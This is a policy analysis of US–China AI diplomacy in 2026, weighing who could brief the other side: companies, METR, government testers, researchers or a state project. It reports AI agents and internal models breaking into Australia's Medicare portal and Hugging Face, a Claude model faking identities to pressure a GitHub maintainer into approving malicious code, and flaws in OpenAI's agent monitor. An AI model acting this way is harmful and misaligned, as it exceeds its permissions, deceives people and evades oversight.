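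Xi and Trump met on 19 November. The Russian news site Life.ru used the broadcast to identify the people at the table. Trump sat with Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his chief of staff and his ambassador to China. Xi sat with He Lifeng, the foreign minister Wang Yi and the senior party official Cai Qi. Nobody the site named is an AI expert, though it may have missed people who were off camera.

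The results were general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks, while Trump rejected global regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced back in Washington that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control but does not mention military decisions.

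It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI, and their governments may count that as the exchange. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate meeting of officials or any comparison of testing methods, though officials could have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Leaving companies out is normal diplomatic practice. R. David Edelman, who has worked on technology policy inside the US government, told Hass that "intergovernmental" generally means companies are not invited. He also said that no state has a monopoly on AI, which makes the practice awkward here. Bessent and He could commit their governments and decide what to disclose, but neither government has said that they brought anyone who could explain how a frontier model behaves.

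### How a warning would reach the other government

The incident channel depends on AI companies even if they never join the talks. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each government owned its weapons and had its own officers guard them, so it would learn of an accident through its chain of command. But an AI incident can begin inside a private company, and the government may not learn of it until someone there decides to report it.

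Before the US government can warn China about an incident, someone has to notice it, work out that an AI system caused it, and tell US officials, who then have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, finds it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show where a warning could be held up.

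In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

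Australia is an American ally, so the delay caused anger but no danger of conflict. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff might have found the intrusion, traced it to an American company's computers and suspected an attack by the US government. The channel is supposed to prevent that kind of misunderstanding, but a warning three months late would be useless, and American officials could not have sent one earlier if OpenAI had not told them.

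The second case became public faster. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that models still in internal use had hacked other organisations' sites. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

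Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that his team tried to use closed American models to defend against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so the team used an open model from China. His account matters for the channel because the victim of an attack may be the first to notice it but be unable to tell whether a rogue model, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service is behind it. The developer's records could settle the question, but only if the developer looks for a connection to the attack and admits it.

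American law does not clearly require a company to report an incident to the federal government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain grave incidents to a state office within 15 days. Its definition covers cases such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. A federal executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for new models, but the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies that joined it promised to report incidents.

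One of Reuters' sources said that Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Company engineers could probably pass on a warning faster than the two governments could, but export rules in both countries could slow them down. The Center for American Progress thinks self-policing is not enough after incidents as serious as those in July.

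Even after officials learn of an incident, they may hesitate to warn the other government, because a warning would reveal that an American model can break into a particular kind of system and that its maker had lost control of it. To be detailed enough to act on, the warning would also have to include the addresses the model used and the flaws it exploited, which only the company would know. If the two governments limit the channel to threats to national security, as Bessent proposed, officials will have to judge how serious an incident is before they fully understand it. A rule based on effects would be easier to apply. For example, each side could promise to report any AI system that gets into a computer in the other country without permission.

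The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and then take questions from the Chinese. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the incident was the most vivid example yet of how people might lose control of advanced AI. The incident is a good subject for a briefing because it is already public and concerns a danger that both governments recognise. But an official could answer only the first few questions. After that the Americans would need someone from OpenAI, whose lawyers would have reason to keep the answers short because state attorneys general were investigating the company over the hack.

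### What the companies asked governments to do

On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." According to Roytburg, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that they were all keeping their promises, and after that build a global alert system.

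Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted incidents reported quickly and shared widely. He made that appeal in the same month that Australia learned of the June break-in. He said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. His claim undercuts the common argument that no company can risk slowing down, though it is hard to check from outside OpenAI.

Delangue, who spoke at the same meeting, saw a greater danger in a few companies and countries controlling AI, and he recommended open models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Altman and Amodei in a television interview that week. Roytburg adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models, and that a few rich companies could most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification. Delangue, Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei did not share a single industry position that a diplomat could take into a negotiation.

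More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already made a broader appeal in an open letter that urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not explain how anyone would set or enforce the pace.

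OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. This gave it more weight than most statements by scientists because two employers had publicly accepted its aim, though not an obligation. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the industry as soon as possible. It could cite any of those adjectives to refuse a particular plan, but "lawful" refers to a real obstacle, antitrust law. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote about coordinating to slow development "as needed". Neither company announced a formal pause.

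Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress wanted him to ask the Chinese about a pause. It argues that Beijing probably believes its own AI companies are under control and fears that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, Chinese officials would have good reason to hear how American companies decide when to stop.

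Anthropic's earlier advice on China makes it a less obvious company to send. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. According to a summary by Fudan University researchers, Anthropic called advanced chips essential for training frontier models. It warned that Chinese companies could reduce the American lead to a few months by exploiting gaps in export controls, renting computing power abroad and copying American models on a large scale.

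A company can want to stay ahead of China and also want both countries to slow down without contradicting itself. A lead would give American companies time for safety work, and without one they might refuse to slow down. But a Chinese official could easily see the two positions as a plan to cut off China's chips first and then fix the pace while the Americans are ahead. Amodei would have to answer that suspicion before anyone in Beijing accepted his views on verification as sincere.

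### Three accounts of research speed-up

The case for pacing depends on how much AI already accelerates AI research, and the companies disagree about this. Anthropic gives its account in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and in the filings for its planned share sale. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's view.

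| Company | What it measured | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February | Said in November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
| OpenAI | In October agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March | Said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028 |
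| Google DeepMind | AI wrote most production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capability rose at a steady rate | Reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A company can have AI write nearly all its code but still get its next model no sooner, because it has to wait weeks for a training run to finish. OpenAI's average also combines tasks with very different results. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate how much work Claude led, so an error in the model's judgement could affect the estimate of its own work.

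Their conclusions are also less clear than they look. Anthropic said it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR, an outside evaluator, has since estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. It credited the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

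The companies' commercial motives do not settle which of them is right. Anthropic wants investors to believe that it is advancing fast, but it can be sued for misleading them in a securities filing. Google owns a great deal of computing power, so it has an interest in the idea that computing power drives progress. In Geneva in 1959, American and Soviet scientists at least fitted their rival formulas to the same explosions, so anyone could see where the formulas disagreed. The AI companies have published no common measurement of research speed. If Washington chose a researcher from Anthropic to brief Beijing, the Chinese would probably hear that the matter was urgent, whereas a researcher from Google DeepMind might have told them in October that it was not.

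### Doubts about the company speakers

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that attacked Anthropic by name and set two conditions for discussing AI with Washington. First, the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. Second, if the Americans then wanted rules, they had to prove that the rules would apply equally to their own companies. The broadcaster said Washington should investigate companies like Anthropic and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. Many analysts read the post as a signal of the government's position.

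The dispute over distillation makes this harder. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can cheaply transfer some of the other model's abilities. The White House has accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and it repeated the accusation after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It also wants closer intelligence-sharing with American AI companies. A researcher from one of those companies might go to Geneva to discuss safety testing while colleagues at home were helping the government build a case against the Chinese participants.

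American companies have also clashed with Washington. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for shared rules. Their independence from Washington might make them easier to believe, but it also means a Chinese listener cannot treat anything they say as an American offer.

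Executives close to both governments also risk coming under suspicion. Huang attended the summits in May and September. In October *The New York Times* reported that, according to US intelligence, China's security ministry had recruited a businesswoman close to him to gather information and perhaps influence Nvidia's position on chip sales. He resigned on 12 November. Stanton notes that no public evidence shows that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that the woman affected Nvidia's decisions. Nvidia said that its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised, and China called the accusation "groundless". Suspicion alone made contact between the two countries riskier, as it had for the weapons laboratories in 1999.

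OpenAI and Anthropic can answer the charge that they want rules only for others. Both endorsed a letter calling for limits on the kind of work they do, and Anthropic wants those limits to be verifiable. Both disclosed the July incidents and interrupted training afterwards, and Altman has promised to slow down again. But these are mostly statements and voluntary acts, while Chinese state television asked for investigations and audits.

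The Center for American Progress considers that demand largely met. Washington already restricts American companies while exempting Chinese open models, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and a new Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models. This assessment is too generous, because the federal restrictions are secret and Beijing cannot check whom they bind. The think tank itself wants the administration to publish them.

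It also suggests that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control, on the grounds that such methods give no company or country a lasting advantage. Publication would make the research easier to discuss with Chinese scientists, but it would not show whether a company follows its own methods. The Illinois audits could show that, but they do not begin until January 2028.

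## 2026: who else could speak for AI development

Washington can hear from people outside the companies without waiting for the Illinois audits. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR is an outside evaluator: it tests AI models or reviews a company's evidence but does not build frontier AI. A month later, American and British government agencies vouched for discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI had made but would not describe. The evidence in both cases was largely secret. It still convinced people outside the companies, but Chinese officials would have less reason to accept it.

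### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed employees about fifteen times. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data.

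METR's evaluators saw much that companies normally hide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their list, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used for different parts of training, internal models' test scores, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they used the dates when models became available to most employees. An outsider who relies on public launches would miss a model that a company uses but never sells. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it knew them only from records and interviews.

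Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed, with little confidence, that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80% of the speed-up.

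Anthropic's employees, by contrast, said in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who repeated the figure in Geneva would be honest but could badly mislead the Chinese about the pace of progress, because quick experiments don't improve a model if they all fail or have to wait for computing power.

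### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

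METR's access still showed that Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was close to twofold, which the company's public statements had obscured. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote only that the speed-up was considerable, though less than twofold. That wording was defensible, but in a private version that METR also read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

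In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide whether to trust METR. METR depends on donations and has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of model use. METR also disclosed that one member of the 2026 team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

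But METR can examine a company only with that company's permission, and it concedes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so METR could not tell a Chinese delegate how much went to safety.

The report persuaded many Americans who follow AI closely to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz. A Chinese official would see that it came from an American organisation in a US government consortium on AI safety, and that Anthropic could censor it. The official might also notice that a finding of rapid progress could help a company about to sell shares.

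METR could not easily remove these doubts by showing the evidence to a Chinese evaluator. It must follow Anthropic's restrictions as well as its own rules, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. An evaluator who learns what a company employee knows takes on many of the same limits on disclosure.

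### The cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they reported the weaknesses promptly and then consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

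The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The government's statements were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after the Americans briefed it.

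The agencies did not need to trust the companies as much as METR's readers have to trust METR, because a cryptographer who knows the method can follow the mathematics or try the attack on test data. By contrast, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw it might reach a different conclusion. Britain's confirmation relied on information from Washington, so it was not wholly independent, but the British agency employs people who can judge such work.

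Everyone else has to judge by how the informed parties behave. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, but they made similar discoveries separately and issued a joint statement. Both moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be a costly way to support a false claim.

Chinese officials can observe the same behaviour, so they would probably accept that the weaknesses exist, but they might distrust the account of what happened next. The NSA collects foreign communications, and an agency that knows how to break a code can read other countries' messages until they stop using it. Because the companies have withheld the dates, Chinese officials cannot tell how long the American government knew before it warned anyone. There is no public evidence that American agencies exploited the weaknesses, but a Chinese delegate would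 have good reason to ask whether they had, and an American researcher could say little beyond the joint statement.

The arrangement resembled the way facts were cleared for the Geneva experts in 1958, except that the companies and the government decided together what to release. The companies describe this as consultation, so the arrangement may have depended on their willingness to cooperate.

### What government testers see for themselves

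Officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses from the companies, but government testers can also discover some things themselves. One way is through the voluntary framework for testing new American models, which was introduced in August after the June executive order and is still secret. The Center for American Progress calls the framework a "de facto licensing system" and reports that critics have sued to force its release.

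Outsiders can therefore only partly work out what officials learn from it. The government's classified benchmark of hacking ability should let testers see how well a model attacks practice targets before customers can use it, without relying on the company's word. But testers learn little from a finished model about how the company trained it or how soon a better one will follow, which METR tried to find out. The framework may also miss models that companies use only internally, such as those that carried out the July break-ins.

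Staff at CAISI, the US testing body, could explain test results to a Chinese delegation, but only if the government cleared them. They can't make commitments themselves, but they could report back to officials who can. Chinese listeners would treat them as government representatives, so their words would be more useful as a signal of American policy than as a neutral judgement of American companies.

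Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's disclosure that during one test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff could discuss the incident from their own records, and nobody would suspect them of advertising for Anthropic. Beijing would not consider the institute neutral because Britain is an American ally, but China did attend the AI safety summit Britain hosted in 2023.

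### Consulting companies or inviting them

Singer wants US officials to seek AI companies' help in preparing for talks, "while being aware of companies' own interests". The two governments could then discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. He would bar both sides from explaining the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data and from sharing specialist knowledge of subjects such as biology. Company experts are well placed to tell officials which details are unsafe to share.

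Singer's plan leaves commitments to officials and lowers the risk of accidental disclosure. It works less well if officials cannot tell when a company's interests have shaped its advice. An official who read only the public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, would have had no reason to question the wording. Officials need either the private figures or a tester who can check them. The plan therefore depends on a strong CAISI, or on evaluators like METR being free to brief the government in full.

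The Center for American Progress proposes a regular US–China working group on the pace of AI development, with officials, scientists, AI companies and private safety organisations from both countries "as appropriate". The group would explore a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Washington would consult its allies before agreeing to any joint testing.

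Such a group could combine technical knowledge with the authority to make commitments, as the chemical weapons talks did when industry advised the negotiators. But its subject would be harder, because slowing AI development would restrict the companies' main product. Competitors would also hear each other's answers, so the companies might say less than they would to their own government. To address this, the two governments could have each company brief its own officials first and invite engineers only for particular technical questions. Chinese engineers would still need permission to travel.

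The reported American idea that companies should "police themselves" would require the least from governments. The companies know their own models and can act faster than diplomats, which helps during a cyberattack. A company can also promise to change its own conduct. But promises without outside checks would not satisfy the demand, made on Chinese state television, for investigations and audits.

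OpenAI's experience supports that demand. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Without the examination, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account of its monitoring. Self-policing could still help if the two governments limited it to exchanging warnings and kept other ways of checking the companies.

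### The call for AI researchers to lead

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that technical experts should do more than advise. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but write in their own names. They say that arms control reduced the danger of nuclear war, but that today's methods of checking compliance cannot cope with military AI. They conclude that AI researchers have to help develop new methods.

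Fujimoto and Benz's best example comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent, because the methods researchers use to study what goes on inside models do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

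The example supports letting researchers lead in inventing ways to check an agreement, but not letting them run the negotiations. Diplomats had already decided which missile to ban, so the physicists had a definite question to answer. The Geneva experts of 1958, who had no such guidance, ended up deciding how much cheating to risk. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and instead recommend measures that build confidence through openness.

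Many of the researchers who know frontier models best work for companies that sell to the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors as a reason for arms control, but these partnerships would also make some company researchers less credible in Beijing. University researchers would be easier to accept as inventors of a method, provided the companies let them try it on real systems.

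### What a technical conversation reveals

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment scholar who found Chinese companies' testing weak, gives a different reason to send experts. He does not expect either government to believe the other's promises. The Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' statements that they take a danger "very seriously". But during a dialogue, he argues, it often becomes "abundantly clear" whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and how to guard against it. The Americans can then combine that impression with what they know of China's interests to predict what it might do.

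This makes it easier for a speaker to be believed, because listeners need to judge only whether the speaker understands the subject, and it also makes knowledge more important. A diplomat can read out a good briefing, but a second or third question about how testers chose their tasks will show whether anyone in the delegation has done this work. Similarly, at Geneva in 1958, the Americans changed their minds about the Soviet scientists' intentions when those scientists showed interest in a sensitive detection system.

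However, a delegate's understanding may not reflect what the companies do. A tester from Shanghai AI Laboratory could give excellent answers while DeepSeek released a model that it had barely tested. Poor answers can also mislead if a government has good testers but keeps them at home. Experts who do similar work on each side would give each other a more reliable impression, especially if each could ask about test procedures and past failures.

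Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, because he would want even adversaries to adopt it, though nobody can measure the two effects that precisely. He also warns against trading Chinese safety work for American concessions on chips, because a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly. The dialogue that began in New York two months later was part of trade consultations, where such bargains are normal.

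### A state-run project

A government could avoid borrowing knowledge from companies by building frontier AI itself. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of thinking. The plan included long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI companies, so the programme might have resembled the contractor-run weapons laboratories, with company staff doing the work and the state paying.

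A government AI project would help a scientist in talks most by making disclosure easier. If the government owned the results, it could clear the scientist to discuss them without asking several companies for permission. The project would also make commitments easier, because a president could promise to stop it or have it inspected. That promise would not cover private companies unless the law also restricted their work. The government would gain first-hand knowledge only if the project attracted the best researchers, whom companies pay far more than governments usually do.

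A government AI project would probably do little to make China believe American scientists, and might make China trust them less. The commission wanted the United States to win a race, so China would have reason to treat the project's scientists as an opponent's weapons designers. The government would probably classify the work, which could end outside assessments like METR's and stop researchers from publishing methods that rivals can now discuss. China might respond with a secret project of its own.

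A state project would also be enormously expensive, because to stay ahead it would have to match a good part of the largest companies' spending or take over what they had built. A law requiring companies to report certain test results and incidents to the government, and allowing officials to share agreed parts of those reports, would bring some of the same benefits for much less money, though it would not give officials the experience of building a model.

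### The alternatives compared

University scientists, former employees and industry associations could fill some of the remaining gaps. In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her reputation helps the companies defend their research, but they do not say that she had examined the weaknesses. An independent cryptographer whom both governments respected could do more if the companies let that person check the method in confidence.

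Former employees understand how a company makes decisions and no longer need its approval for everything they say. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law still bind them, and their knowledge goes out of date. If METR's benchmark estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in about two years at the old rate, so someone who left at the start of that year would have missed a lot. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, advises Americans to "honestly show what we're observing" to influence China. She can help plan a briefing on the Hugging Face incident, but she was not there when it happened.

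The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could collect the companies' views so that a government wouldn't have to ask each one separately. Its members have already agreed to share some information about threats and weaknesses with each other. But all of its known members are American, and it could tell Beijing only what competing companies were willing to say together. The companies disagree about how fast AI research is speeding up, so a joint answer might be too vague to be useful.

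The table shows how each of these options does on the four tests. The entries are judgements, and would depend heavily on who was chosen and what the talks were about.

| Speaker | Knows | May disclose | Can commit | Is believed by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing bodies | Results of their own tests, less about training and future models | What their government clears | No, but they report to people who can | As official representatives; the British institute somewhat more as a third party |
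| Outside evaluators such as METR | A great deal, when a company opens its records | Conclusions, but not the evidence a company redacts | No | More than a company, though Beijing may doubt American evaluators |
| University scientists | Methods and public models | Their own work, within export rules | No | Often, on questions of method |
| Former company staff | How a company works, with knowledge that ages quickly | Public matters, within their agreements | No | When they criticise the company more than when they praise it |
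| Frontier Model Forum | What its members choose to share | What its members and the law allow | Only its members, if they agree | As a voice for American industry |
| Mixed delegation | The most, if the companies send testers | Different limits for each member | Yes, through its officials | On technical points that the other side can question |
| State-run AI project | Its own models, if it can attract the researchers | What the government clears | Yes, for the project itself | Probably little, if its declared aim is to win a race |
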